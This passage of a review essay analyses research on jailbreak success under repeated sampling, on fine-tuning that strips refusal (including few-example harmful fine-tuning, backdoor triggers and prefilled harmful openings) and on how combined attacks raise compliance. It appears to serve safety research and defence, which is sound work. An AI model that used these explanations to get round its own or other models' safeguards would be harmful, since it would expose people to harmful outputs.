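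In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assumed that the chances of success follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. This assumption produces a power law when there are many attempts. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

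They also found that an attack that works better than another on a single attempt can do worse after 15. Differences in difficulty between requests can explain this. An attack that always works on 30% of requests and never on the rest stays at 30% however often someone repeats it, while one with a 5% chance per attempt on every request reaches 54% after 15 attempts.

### A barrier with two parts

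Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, tried to explain where the spread comes from. He borrowed a model from physics in which a particle trapped in a valley sometimes escapes over a barrier by chance. For one answer to one variation of a request, the probability of complying is

*p* = e^(−α − η/*T*)

with a maximum of 1. Here *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. The baseline barrier, α, is the same for every variation of a request. The variable barrier, η, is drawn afresh for each variation from an exponential distribution, in which low barriers are common and high ones rare. Its average height is 1/β, so a request with a larger β is more susceptible to variations.

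Five parameters describe a whole set of requests: the average and spread of α, the average and spread of log β, and the correlation between α and log β. At a temperature of 1, a request with a baseline barrier of 2 has a 5.0% chance of success on a variation with η = 1 and a 0.7% chance on one with η = 3.

Biroli fitted the model to five open-weight models. The last column below is worked out from his published averages of log β:

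| Model | Average baseline barrier | Typical variable barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat | 2.14 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, chat | 1.81 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 0.47 | 7.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, chat | 2.68 | 0.40 |

Post-training evidently raised both barriers in Qwen2.5-7B. Gemma's resistance is nearly all baseline, while Llama's is nearly all variable.

Temperature can test the split between the baseline barrier and the variable part, because it should affect only the variable part. Biroli used data from a temperature of 1 to predict the success rates of Qwen2.5-3B at four other temperatures. His errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of a version in which temperature acted on the whole barrier. But the baseline barrier depends on the attack. In the same model, its average was 5.0 under the weakest random variations and 1.4 under the strongest.

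The main test was extrapolation to more variations of a request. Biroli fitted the parameters to 100 variations of each of 400 requests, with 300 answers per variation, then ran two Qwen chat models on 10,000 variations of each request, with one answer per variation. Beyond the first 100 variations, his predictions of the share still refused were typically off by a factor of 1.2 in both models, compared with factors of 1.6 and 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' method. Biroli's method also did better on requests left out of the fit.

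The choice of judge affects these results less than one might expect. The main judge marked 4.4% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers as unsafe, but a human audit confirmed only 14% of those. A stricter judge marked 0.3%, of which the audit confirmed 79%. Using the stricter labels raised the fitted barriers considerably, but the extrapolations became more accurate.

### Whether the exponent drifts

Biroli disputes that the curve is a power law at all. In his model, the barriers that requests present, averaged over variations, follow roughly a normal distribution. Extremely hard requests are then too rare to sustain a fixed exponent, and the exponent keeps rising as attempts accumulate. He measured this in Qwen2.5-7B:

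| Attempts | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent, main judge | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Exponent, stricter judge | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

Ten times as many attempts would roughly halve the share still refused if the exponent were 0.33, and would cut it to about an eighth if the exponent were 0.89. A forecast that holds the early exponent fixed will therefore overstate how many refusals remain.

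Some of this rise would occur even if Hughes and colleagues' formula were exactly right, because Biroli's exponent describes the share still refused, which starts near 100% and can fall only slowly at first. But when Biroli fitted that formula to the first 100 attempts, it gave exponents of only 0.13 to 0.28 over this range. The rest of the rise is good evidence against a fixed power law, at least for this model and kind of attack.

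### The disputed exponential term

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report a different departure from the power law. They describe the share still refused as

*C* *N*^(−ν) e^(−μ*N*)

The first part is a power law, and the last is an exponential that eventually dominates if μ is above 0. In their account, μ is 0 when some requests have a chance of success arbitrarily close to zero. If even the request least likely to succeed has a 0.1% chance per attempt, μ is about 0.001, and the exponential part shrinks by a factor of 2.7 every 1,000 attempts.

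Halder and colleagues attribute the exponential term to the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training. Llama and OLMo models followed a power law on plain harmful requests, and the exponential term appeared when the researchers added adversarial text. A stronger GPT model stayed close to a power law even under attack, while Llama-3.2-3B clearly departed from it. The researchers measured each request's chance of a safe answer from Llama-3.2-3B and found that the adversarial text changed the distribution at its safest end. On this view, no request is almost certain to get a safe answer under a strong attack.

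Biroli thinks the exponential can come from the size of the test set. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once the model has answered the others, the rest of the curve is the exponential for that request alone. He checked this by drawing random subsets of his 400 requests. With larger subsets, the curve departed from his prediction later.

The break also depended on the judge. For Qwen2.5-3B, it came after about 100 attempts with the main judge, but with the stricter judge it should come only after about 20,000, which is beyond the range of the experiment. Nearly all the main judge's unsafe verdicts on the 20 hardest requests were false alarms, so the early exponential mostly reflected the judge's errors.

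Halder and colleagues' comparison does not rule out Biroli's explanation. Suppose that, in test sets of the same size, the hardest request has a 0.001% chance of compliance on a plain attempt and a 0.1% chance with adversarial text. The exponential would then appear after roughly 100,000 plain attempts or 1,000 adversarial ones, so a researcher who stopped at 10,000 would see it only with adversarial text.

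Biroli's experiments don't refute Halder and colleagues either, because he tested only random variations and says his model does not cover attacks that someone refines step by step. Each explanation could be right for different attacks. To separate them, researchers could hold a strong attack fixed and add more requests to the set. If the attack gives every request some minimum chance of succeeding, the exponential should settle at a fixed rate. If the exponential only reflects the hardest request in the set, it should keep moving to larger numbers of attempts.

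### One boundary or several

Biroli assumes that a single flat boundary in activation space separates safe from unsafe text. He cites Arditi and colleagues and Wollschläger and colleagues for this, although Wollschläger and colleagues argue for several refusal directions. His model still produces graded behaviour, because each answer crosses the boundary with a probability that varies continuously. For a typical request to Qwen2.5-3B, the fitted baseline barrier of 1.81 limits the chance of crossing on any variation to about 16%. If each variation set a switch before Qwen began to write, Qwen would give the same kind of answer all 300 times.

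The fit is much weaker evidence that there is only one boundary. Biroli notes that when each variation gets a single answer, the curve depends only on each request's average chance of success. Any mechanism that gives the same distribution of averages produces the same curve.

His formula can also describe two safeguards. The expression e^(−α − η/*T*) equals e^(−α) multiplied by e^(−η/*T*), which is the layered model's rule for two mechanisms that must both fail. In the earlier example, one fails 13.5% of the time and the other 36.8%, giving the same 5.0%. On this reading, random variations affect only the second safeguard. The single-scale model fits about as well, because the logarithm of a small probability is almost the same as its log-odds. A normal spread of barriers then amounts to a normal spread of starting points.

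Biroli also found two directions inside Qwen2.5-3B that affected compliance. One separated safe answers from unsafe ones, and the other predicted from the prompt how well a variation would work. Adding the first while the model read the prompt raised compliance from 6.1% to 12.0%, and adding the second raised it to 15.6%. Subtracting them lowered it to 4.2% and 2.5%. A random direction had little effect. This is further evidence of graded control, but the two directions could carry separate safeguards or feed one decision. The second may also mostly reflect the variations' effect rather than cause it, since shifting the model along it by as much as the variations naturally differ had only about a thirtieth of the expected effect.

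A safeguard that random variations could never defeat would make the model refuse some requests no matter how many variations were tried. When Biroli counted only answers that both judges called unsafe, Qwen2.5-7B refused 43 of the 400 requests through all 10,000 variations, so such a safeguard could have protected at most about 11% of the requests. Those 43 may just have a very low chance of success per attempt, since a request with a one-in-100,000 chance would still be refused after 10,000 attempts about 90% of the time.

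## How fine-tuning removes refusal

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on new examples. Unlike steering, long prompts and repeated attempts, it changes the model's weights, and a small amount of it can undo most refusals. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study led by Xiangyu Qi in which fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples raised GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites another 2023 study that removed GPT-4's protections with 95% success through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Both models are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current hosted services, whose providers can also screen training data and filter answers.

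Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken refusal. The first three rows of the table come from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), and the last two come from *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The harmful requests differed between the papers, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

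| Model | Harmless training task | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Summarising dialogues | 1.5% | 23.4% |
| Llama-2 7B | School mathematics | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | Summarising dialogues | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | General instructions | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General instructions | 3.2% | 9.8% |

The damage depends on the model as well as the task. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026), training on mathematics raised the average harmfulness of a small Qwen3 model's answers from 1.24 to 3.42 on a scale of 1 to 5, but a small Llama 3.2 model's average rose only from 1.11 to 1.38. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that even minimal harmful fine-tuning substantially degrades refusal, and that preserving the geometry of the model's internal representations during training protects refusal.

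### The first few tokens of an answer

Qi and colleagues argue that refusal is easy to remove because safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. Using 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer, they compared base and chat models' predictions at every token of the answer. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, the divergence was high at the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

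Changing only the opening can make harmful answers very rare, because the probability of a whole answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

If training cuts the first factor from 50% to 0.1% and leaves the second at 80%, the probability of a harmful answer falls from 40% to 0.08%. Anything that restores the opening's probability to 50% brings the probability of a harmful answer back to 40%.

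Base models learn in pretraining that text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. When Qi and colleagues started the Llama-2 base model's answers with a stock refusal phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Safety training could therefore succeed just by making those openings more likely.

This would also explain why harmful fine-tuning works so fast. The chat model's predictions are furthest from the harmful examples at the first few tokens, so those tokens produce the largest errors and the largest weight updates. Qi and colleagues followed Llama-2 7B through the first six updates. The log-odds in the last column are worked out from their compliance rates:

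| Updates | Compliance | Log-odds of complying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | −4.2 |
| 2 | 22.4% | −1.2 |
| 4 | 76.4% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 87.9% | 2.0 |

The log-odds of refusal changed most in the first two updates and nearly as much in the next two. In percentages, the same change looks like a sudden collapse between the second and fourth updates.

### Two tests of the shallow account

Qi and colleagues repeated the harmful fine-tuning with a penalty for changing the model's predictions, strong for the first five tokens of each answer and weak for the rest. Compliance with harmful requests after training was 4.6% instead of 88.9% in Llama-2, and 1.9% instead of 81.6% in Gemma. When the fine-tuning data were dialogue summaries, the penalty held compliance to 3.2% instead of 23.4% and barely reduced the quality of the summaries. Most of the loss of refusal in these experiments evidently required changes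 to the first few tokens.

In the other test, researchers trained Llama-2 to recover, using examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. This made the model diverge more from the base model deep into harmful answers. Before this training, the model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% when given 40. Afterward, the rates were 2.8% and 4.5%. The retrained model also resisted two other kinds of attack better, and its general usefulness barely declined.

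Harmful fine-tuning still broke the retrained model's refusal, though in several cases less badly than the original's. Refusal that extends further into an answer is therefore not necessarily much harder to train away. The shallow account explains well why a harmful opening is so effective, but it only partly explains why fine-tuning removes refusal.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why training mainly affects the start of a response. When a model learns to predict a token to which it already gives probability *p*, the learning signal on that token's logit is 1 − *p*. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 2%, the signal is 0.98. If a later word has a probability of 99% because the refusal is already under way, the signal is 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove more generally that if the base model gives each later token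 a probability above 1 − ε, the learning signal at those positions is at most a constant times √(2ε).

With ε at 0.01, that factor is 0.14. But Lyu and colleagues found that the probability of later tokens levelled off at around 0.5 in two Llama base models. With ε at 0.5, the factor is 1, so the bound guarantees no reduction. They present the measurement as support for a softer version of their assumption. It makes their explanation plausible, but doesn't show that the explanation accounts for the full difference between early and late tokens.

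The pattern also appears outside ordinary chat models. Diffusion language models fill in a whole answer over many rounds instead of writing it from left to right. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) reports that their refusal words still appeared mostly within the first 8% of rounds and near the start of the text. *First Token Matters* (2026) reports that the refusal signal in reasoning models can drop around the first token they write, although one model showed a similar drop on harmless requests.

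Other training methods can extend the effect of safety training to more tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that its staged method suppressed unsafe answers more strongly between token positions 20 and 100 than standard preference training did, with average suppression of 9.0 compared with 3.3. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment of the request before deciding whether to refuse, which spreads the effect of safety training across that assessment.

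### Safety tokens

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, asked whether refusal depends on particular words. They ranked every token in Qwen2.5-7B's vocabulary by how much more probable it was in the chat model than in the base model while each read the chat model's answers to harmful requests. The top 50, which they call safety tokens, include "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". They then made these tokens more likely or banned them altogether, and did the same with 50 random tokens:

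| Change | Compliance, safety tokens | Compliance, random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Made more likely | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Banned | 41.5% | 34.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model can't find other words with which to refuse. The last row suggests otherwise. Banning all 50 tokens raised compliance by only 8 points, so the share of safe answers fell from 66.5% to 58.5%. Some of those answers may have been garbled rather than refusals, since the ban covered very common words. Still, these tokens seem better at producing refusal than they are necessary for it. (The name that the paper gives for the tested model is the one it elsewhere uses for the base version, which would explain the high starting rate. If so, the middle row mostly repeats Qi and colleagues' result with refusal phrases.)

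During harmful fine-tuning, the chat model's average confidence in the safety tokens fell along with its safety score. The same change in the weights could have caused both declines, but preserving that confidence does help maintain refusal. When Wang and colleagues penalised changes to it during training, compliance stayed below 10% on one set of harmful requests and between 13.5% and 29.5% on another.

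### The safety basin

These studies describe how fine-tuning changes answers, but not how far the weights can move before refusal fails. Peng and colleagues measured this by moving the weights in random directions:

new weights = original weights + α × direction

They scaled each direction so that at α = 1 the change to every layer would be as large as the layer's own weights. They then tested the model on 80 harmful requests at about twenty values of α between −0.5 and 0.5. In four chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Vicuna families, compliance stayed near its original level as α first moved away from 0, then rose almost all at once. They called the region where the model still refuses the "safety basin".

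Llama-2 7B wrote fluently until α was beyond about 0.4 in either direction, and compliance was already high before that, so most of this rise was not due to gibberish. The counts came from phrase matching, which treats gibberish as compliance, but a classifier gave a similar basin. Llama-2 13B had a wider basin than the 7B model.

Peng and colleagues turned the curve into a score by measuring the share of requests that the model did not answer and averaging it over many random shifts. Llama-2 7B scored 85.3 and Vicuna 73.3. After fine-tuning on the smallest of three amounts of harmful data, Llama-2 complied with 85.2% of requests and Vicuna with 89.2%. Llama-2 complied less often, as expected from the scores, but this is weak evidence because only two models were compared and both lost most of their refusals. Adding an equal amount of safe data to the harmful data kept both models inside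 the basin, with compliance near zero.

The basin also depends on the prompt. One Mistral model's score fell from 74.1 to 20.8 without its default system prompt. Much of the margin can therefore come from the system prompt rather than the weights. Llama-2's system prompt similarly preserved refusals after the refusal direction was removed.

### Whether a sharp edge means a switch

A single switch would produce a step-like curve, and averaging over requests cannot have created the step. But random changes to the weights affect everything a model does. For example, in a few sample answers printed by Peng and colleagues, Llama-2 solved an easy arithmetic problem and answered a harmful request at α = −0.25. At α = +0.25, it refused the harmful request but could no longer solve the arithmetic problem.

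Chen and colleagues ran the same kind of test on other abilities and found that they have basins too. In Qwen2.5-7B, scores for school mathematics and general knowledge stayed constant until α reached a certain size, and collapsed at a larger α. The coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.74 over the first two-thirds of the distance to total failure, then to 0 over the last third. The safety basin was about as wide as the general knowledge basin in the Qwen and Llama models, but much narrower in the Mistral model. A curve of this kind is poor evidence that a single switch controls refusal, just as it is poor evidence that one controls arithmetic.

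The basin's edge comes partly from the scoring method. Chen and colleagues marked each answer right or wrong, and when they scored models by the probability of the right answer instead, the landscape was smooth. They think this is why Peng and colleagues saw abilities decline gradually. But they argue that scoring isn't the whole explanation, because inside a basin the model often changed its wording and still reached the right answer. Larger models had wider and clearer basins. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model hardly had one, and the 32-billion model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's.

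The basin's width also depends on the direction of movement. Every ability collapsed at the smallest distance Chen and colleagues tested along the most damaging direction they could find. Refusal also failed quickly along the direction of harmful fine-tuning, but mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up. Fine-tuning therefore differs from random damage, and this selective loss is much better evidence than the basin that refusal has some machinery of its own.

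A calculation by Springer and colleagues shows why random weight changes have so little effect on refusal. If *d* of a model's *n* weight directions affect refusal, a random change puts only about *d*/*n* of its squared length into them. With 1,000 such directions among 7 billion, that is one part in 7 million. Training can put a far larger share of its change into those directions.

Chen and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much safety can survive any fine-tuning, as long as the weights move only a short distance. The proof applies to a model with random noise added to its weights:

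safety after training ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(safety before) − distance moved / σ)

Here σ is the size of the noise on each weight, and Φ gives the share of the standard normal distribution below a given value. They found that Qwen2.5-7B stays at least 90% safe with σ at 0.003. If fine-tuning then moves the weights a total distance of 0.003, the guaranteed minimum drops to 61%. The random noise, spread over 7 billion weights, moves them a total distance of about 250. So the model tolerates random changes tens of thousands of times larger than the deliberate changes the proof covers.

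Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a simpler picture of this unevenness in *AsFT*. They defined an alignment direction as the difference between a chat model's weights and its base model's. Llama-2 kept refusing when its weights were moved far along that direction, but stopped after a short move along directions produced by harmful fine-tuning. Penalising changes perpendicular to the alignment direction kept the average harmful-answer rate at 4.1%, compared with 21.5% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data mixtures. They note that harmful directions are almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, but so are most directions in such a large space, including the random ones they used for comparison.

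### Curvature and the fourth-power law

If few weight directions affect refusal, training on an unrelated task ought to miss them. Springer and colleagues offer a theory of why it often doesn't, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition. It has three parts:

1. **Concentrated sensitivity.** A safety skill such as refusal depends strongly on a few weight directions and hardly at all on the rest.
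2. **A harmless start.** The first training update is almost perpendicular to those sensitive directions.
3. **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the slope of the new task's training loss turns towards the sensitive directions.

A model with two weights shows how the third part works. Suppose that *x* doesn't affect refusal and *y* does, that both start at 0, and that the new task's loss is −*x* − *cxy*. Training moves each weight down the slope. The slope in *y* is −*cx*, which is zero at the start, so only *x* changes at first. As *x* grows, training begins to change *y* too. After a short training time *t*, *x* is about *t* and *y* is about ½*ct*², so *y* changes slowly at first and then faster.

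Springer and colleagues measure alignment loss as the fall in the average log-probability of ideal answers. Near the starting point, it grows with the square of the distance moved in a sensitive direction. If λ is the sensitivity of refusal to *y*, then

alignment loss ≈ ½ λ *y*² ≈ λ *c*² *t*⁴ / 8

Doubling the training time would multiply the loss by 16. The early damage would be too small to notice, and the later damage would look sudden although the underlying change was smooth. The theory also implies that a defence that only blocks movement along the initially sensitive directions will eventually fail, because those directions rotate as the weights change.

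The derivation assumes that the original model already gives ideal answers exactly the right probabilities, though an appendix replaces this with a weaker condition. It treats training as a smooth flow and covers only the early part. Even there, the training time *t* must be large enough for the curved movement to outweigh any small initial movement into the sensitive directions.

The proof also has a gap. It shows that the loss is at least a term in *t*⁴ minus an error that could be as large as a constant times *t*³. For small *t*, this error can exceed the *t*⁴ term; at *t* = 0.1, *t*³ is ten times *t*⁴. A tighter argument might remove the error, but the published proof does not establish fourth-power growth at the start of training.

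The experiments tested only part of the theory. Springer and colleagues used 100 safe answers to estimate the sensitivity of two small models and found it concentrated in few directions, as the first part of the theory requires. They then calculated how much of each fine-tuned model's weight change lay in those directions. When they trained all the weights, this overlap was mostly higher for harmful or subtly harmful data than for harmless data. When they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead, the overlap did not clearly track harmfulness. The mathematics data was also in the low-overlap group, yet it raised the Qwen3 model's harmfulness score to 3.42, close to the 3.98 produced by openly harmful data.

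They did not measure the curvature coupling, which would take too much computation, or follow the loss over time to estimate the exponent. Qi and colleagues' six updates can't replace those measurements because they used harmful examples. Such examples push directly against refusal from the start, so the theory predicts growth with the square of time. A good test would be to train copies of one model on harmful and harmless data, record the probabilities of ideal answers after every update, and check whether the early exponents are near 2 for the harmful data and 4 for the harmless data.

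### Abrupt and gradual loss

Refusal fails abruptly when researchers change a model's weights at random, but often gradually when they train them. When Yang and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on Llama-2, the model gave harmful answers 2.4% of the time with no harmful data in the mixture. As they raised the harmful share in four equal steps, the rate rose to 16.4%, 17.6%, 24.4% and 46.8%. These are averages from separate training runs, so they don't show whether the model suddenly stopped refusing any particular request.

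Harmless training can also stop partway. Bach and colleagues calculated the basin score for Qwen2.5-7B before and after training on different selections from one harmless dataset:

| Training examples | Basin score | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 2.1% |
| Those producing moderate updates | 65.5 | 5.8% |
| Random | 57.0 | 12.7% |
| Those producing the largest updates | 48.8 | 18.4% |

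Llama 3.1 8B showed the same order. The largest updates tended to come from examples that required very short answers, which differ most from a chat model's usual style. Training on these examples also moved the models' predictions closest to those of the base models.

The basin shrank here while the model was still refusing most requests. Compliance can rise before fine-tuning pushes a model out of the basin, and each round of training can leave less room for the next. The common picture, in which refusal stays intact until the model crosses the edge, is therefore too simple. The process may be partly reversible. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a repair method that gave a fine-tuned Qwen model a broader basin with a less abrupt edge. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes writing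 the original model's refusal direction back into the weights.

### Fragility and the number of mechanisms

Because so little training can remove refusal, it is tempting to conclude that refusal rests on a single mechanism. But fine-tuning can disable several at once. In the layered model, the probability of complying is the product of the safeguards' failure probabilities, *f*₁ × *f*₂. Training on examples of compliance minimises

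−log *f*₁ − log *f*₂

and the push on the log-odds of each safeguard's failure is 1 − *f*. A safeguard that fails 10% of the time gets a push of 0.9, while one that already fails 90% of the time gets 0.1. Training therefore acts most strongly on whichever safeguard is still working. A prompt that gets past one safeguard has no such tendency to weaken the next, so layers could protect a model well against prompts and badly against fine-tuning.

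A model that complies with most harmful requests after fine-tuning may still have its original refusal mechanism. Qi and colleagues also trained models to comply only when a harmful request contained a hidden trigger. Llama-2 then complied with 90.9% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and 7.6% of those that didn't. For Gemma, the figures were 82.3% and 2.0%. In both models, training had added a way to bypass refusal and left most of the refusal in place. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning might similarly add a tendency to comply that outweighs an intact refusal signal.

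The shallow account also doesn't establish how many mechanisms produce refusal, since it describes the model's output and not its internal parts. Several detectors could act by raising the probability of the same opening words. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied weights from chat models into their base models. Refusal transferred mainly through the feed-forward networks, but adding more blocks of chat-model weights sometimes reduced it. Because the effect of each block depends on which others are present, we can't infer the number of mechanisms from the number of blocks that matter.

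## How attacks combine

Most results from a single kind of pressure fit more than one model of refusal. The predictions of the switch, single-scale and layered models differ more when two pressures act together. Few researchers have measured combinations to test those predictions, and the most precise measurements come from questions that don't involve refusal.

### Steering and examples on one scale

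Bigelow and colleagues' formula for steering and examples starts from Bayes' theorem. Suppose a language model gives some probability to a concept, such as a particular personality that its answers should match. After it reads some examples,

log-odds of concept = log-odds before the examples + log (P(examples | concept) / P(examples | no concept))

The examples affect only the last term. Language models learn less from each further example, so Bigelow and colleagues multiply the number of examples, *N*, by a discount, *N*^(−α). Without the discount, each example would count as equal, independent evidence. With it, the total evidence is γ*N*^(1−α), where γ sets its strength. If α is 0.5, four times as many examples supply twice the evidence.

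Steering affects the other term. The derivation assumes that the model represents the concept along one direction, and that the log-odds rise in a straight line with the component along it. Adding *m* times the direction then raises the log-odds by *am*, whatever the prompt contains. Because this shift doesn't depend on the examples, it acts like a change in the prior. With *b* as the starting log-odds, the full formula is

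log-odds = *b* + *am* + γ*N*^(1−α)

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the model matches the concept half the time:

*N*\* = [−(*b* + *am*) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

For example, if *b* is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, steering changes the number of examples needed as follows:

| Shift in log-odds from steering | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed for 50% | 25 | 16 | 9 | 4 |

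The paper predicts sudden transitions near these crossover points. With 16 examples, moving the shift from −1 to +1 raises the probability from 27% to 73%. The change is steep but continuous. Without steering, the probability rises from 12% to 88% as the number of examples increases from 4 to 36.

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each set covering a different personality or outlook. "Yes" matched that personality or outlook in half of the questions, so a general tendency to agree could not produce the effect. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to average probabilities, leaving out some steering strengths each time. The formula's predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured ones, in addition to the 0.98 correlation for the omitted strengths.

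A pure switch could not easily produce this pattern. In the worked example, the starting probability is 1.8%, and either four examples or a steering shift of 2 raises it to 12%. Using both raises it to 50%, but a switch would allow at most 22%.

However, a high correlation doesn't show that addition in log-odds fits better than other rules, because many smooth formulas could predict the result at one steering strength from the results at neighbouring strengths. The formula also holds only for moderate steering, and steering had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini. More importantly, three of the five personalities were malign, but the model never had to decline anything, so a safeguard that responds to harmful requests might have stayed inactive. The study is good evidence that the effects of steering and examples can add up on one scale, but only indirect evidence that they do so for refusal.

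*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested how steering changes the success of adversarial prompts, and found that steering does so partly by interfering with refusal. Ablating the refusal component reduced this effect but did not fully restore the model's original resistance. Some of the effect may therefore bypass the measured refusal direction, although an imperfect estimate of that direction would also leave some of the effect in place.

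### Examples with other prompt attacks

Anil and colleagues combined many-shot prompting with two other attacks on Claude 2.0 and similar models. One was a competing-objectives prompt, which sets a model's training to be helpful against its training to refuse. Adding it made harmful answers more likely at every prompt length they tested. This result fits all three models of refusal, because even under the switch model, a second attack can succeed on requests where the first fails.

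The other attack, an adversarial suffix, greatly increased the probability of a harmful answer when the prompt contained no examples but had much less effect when it contained many. Anil and colleagues suspect that the suffix's effect depends on its position in the prompt, which changes as examples are added. When they optimised a new suffix on prompts containing ten examples, its effect no longer depended strongly on the number of examples. That supports their explanation, but they also changed how often the suffix appeared, which could have contributed to the result.

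The single-scale model offers another explanation, because the experiment measured −log P(harmful answer), which cannot fall below 0. Suppose a suffix always adds 6 to the log-odds of a harmful answer. If the probability starts at 0.1%, the suffix raises it to 29%, and the measure falls by 5.7. If examples have already raised the probability to 50%, the suffix raises it to 99.8%, and the measure falls by only 0.7. A constant effect on the log-odds can therefore appear to fade as examples accumulate. But the second suffix's effect should then appear to fade similarly, so this explanation can't easily account for both results.

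### When one change spoils another

*Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi et al., 2026) tested 132 ordered pairs of prompt changes on three older hosted models. Most pairs worked no better than the more effective of their two changes. A few did better, but none did so on all three models. At first sight this favours the switch model, in which failed attacks make no partial progress.

A simpler explanation is that the second change often erased the first before the model read the prompt. Suppose each change alone raises compliance from 1% to 10%, and their effects add in log-odds, so that both together would raise it to 55%. If the second erases the first in 90% of prompts, the measured rate is 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 10%, or about 15%. An experimenter could mistake this result for evidence that the two changes succeed on the same requests.

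Bugnot and colleagues used classifiers to check whether traces of both changes remained, and discarded the pairs that failed most often. This only reduces the problem, because a trace of a change may survive without its full effect, or the combined changes may obscure the request so badly that the model can't answer it harmfully even if it doesn't refuse. The comparison is also uneven, because the rates for pairs came only from prompts that passed the check, while the rates for single changes came from all 520.

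Their definition of success doesn't test any of the combination rules either. A pair of attacks that raises compliance from 10% to 12% counts as an improvement, though independent attacks would reach 18%. Small differences may also be due to chance. For one model, the median pair left 134 usable prompts, which gives a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points at a 10% success rate.

### Three parts of one framing

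Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, divided each of four role-play framings into three parts and tested every combination of parts on 457 harmful requests. The table averages their results for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, with the parts labelled A, B and C. The last two columns are calculated from the results for no parts and for single parts. Refusal and compliance don't add up to 100% because some answers were neither.

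| Parts present | Refusal | Compliance | Switch model's maximum | Addition in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% | | |
| A | 73.3% | 17.7% | | |
| B | 64.0% | 19.3% | | |
| C | 64.6% | 26.4% | | |
| A and B | 23.6% | 50.5% | 23.1% | 24.2% |
| A and C | 40.3% | 50.9% | 30.2% | 32.3% |
| B and C | 23.7% | 65.8% | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% | 35.6% | 41.4% |

Every combination of attacks produced far more compliance than a single-switch model predicts if the attacks act separately. Adding their effects in log-odds is only slightly more accurate, with predictions 19 to 39 points too low.

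The single-scale model could still be right if some requests are much easier than others. Without framing, the three models complied with 0.5% to 4.5% of one set of requests and 14.5% to 35.4% of the other. Suppose models always answer 13% of requests and, without framing, answer the rest about 1% of the time. The single-part results then imply larger pushes on the difficult requests. Adding those pushes in log-odds predicts 39%, 56%, 63% and 90% for the four combinations, much closer to the measured 51%, 51%, 66% and 80%. But 13% is only an illustration, and the predictions are sensitive to it. With 10%, the prediction for A with B falls to 27%.

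In these measurements, the misfit also appears to be mainly at low compliance rates, where a few easy requests can dominate the average. When part A is already present, adding the effects of B and C in log-odds predicts 83% compliance for all three parts together, close to the measured 80%.

A layered model can fit about as well. If three independent safeguards each failed 52% of the time, compliance would be 14% with all of them working. If each part of the framing disabled a different safeguard, compliance would rise to 27% with one part, 52% with two and 100% with all three. Two safeguards would not be enough if each part disabled exactly one, because two of the three parts would then disable the same safeguard, and combining those two should produce no more compliance than the stronger one alone. Every pair produced compliance at least 24 points higher than its stronger part alone.

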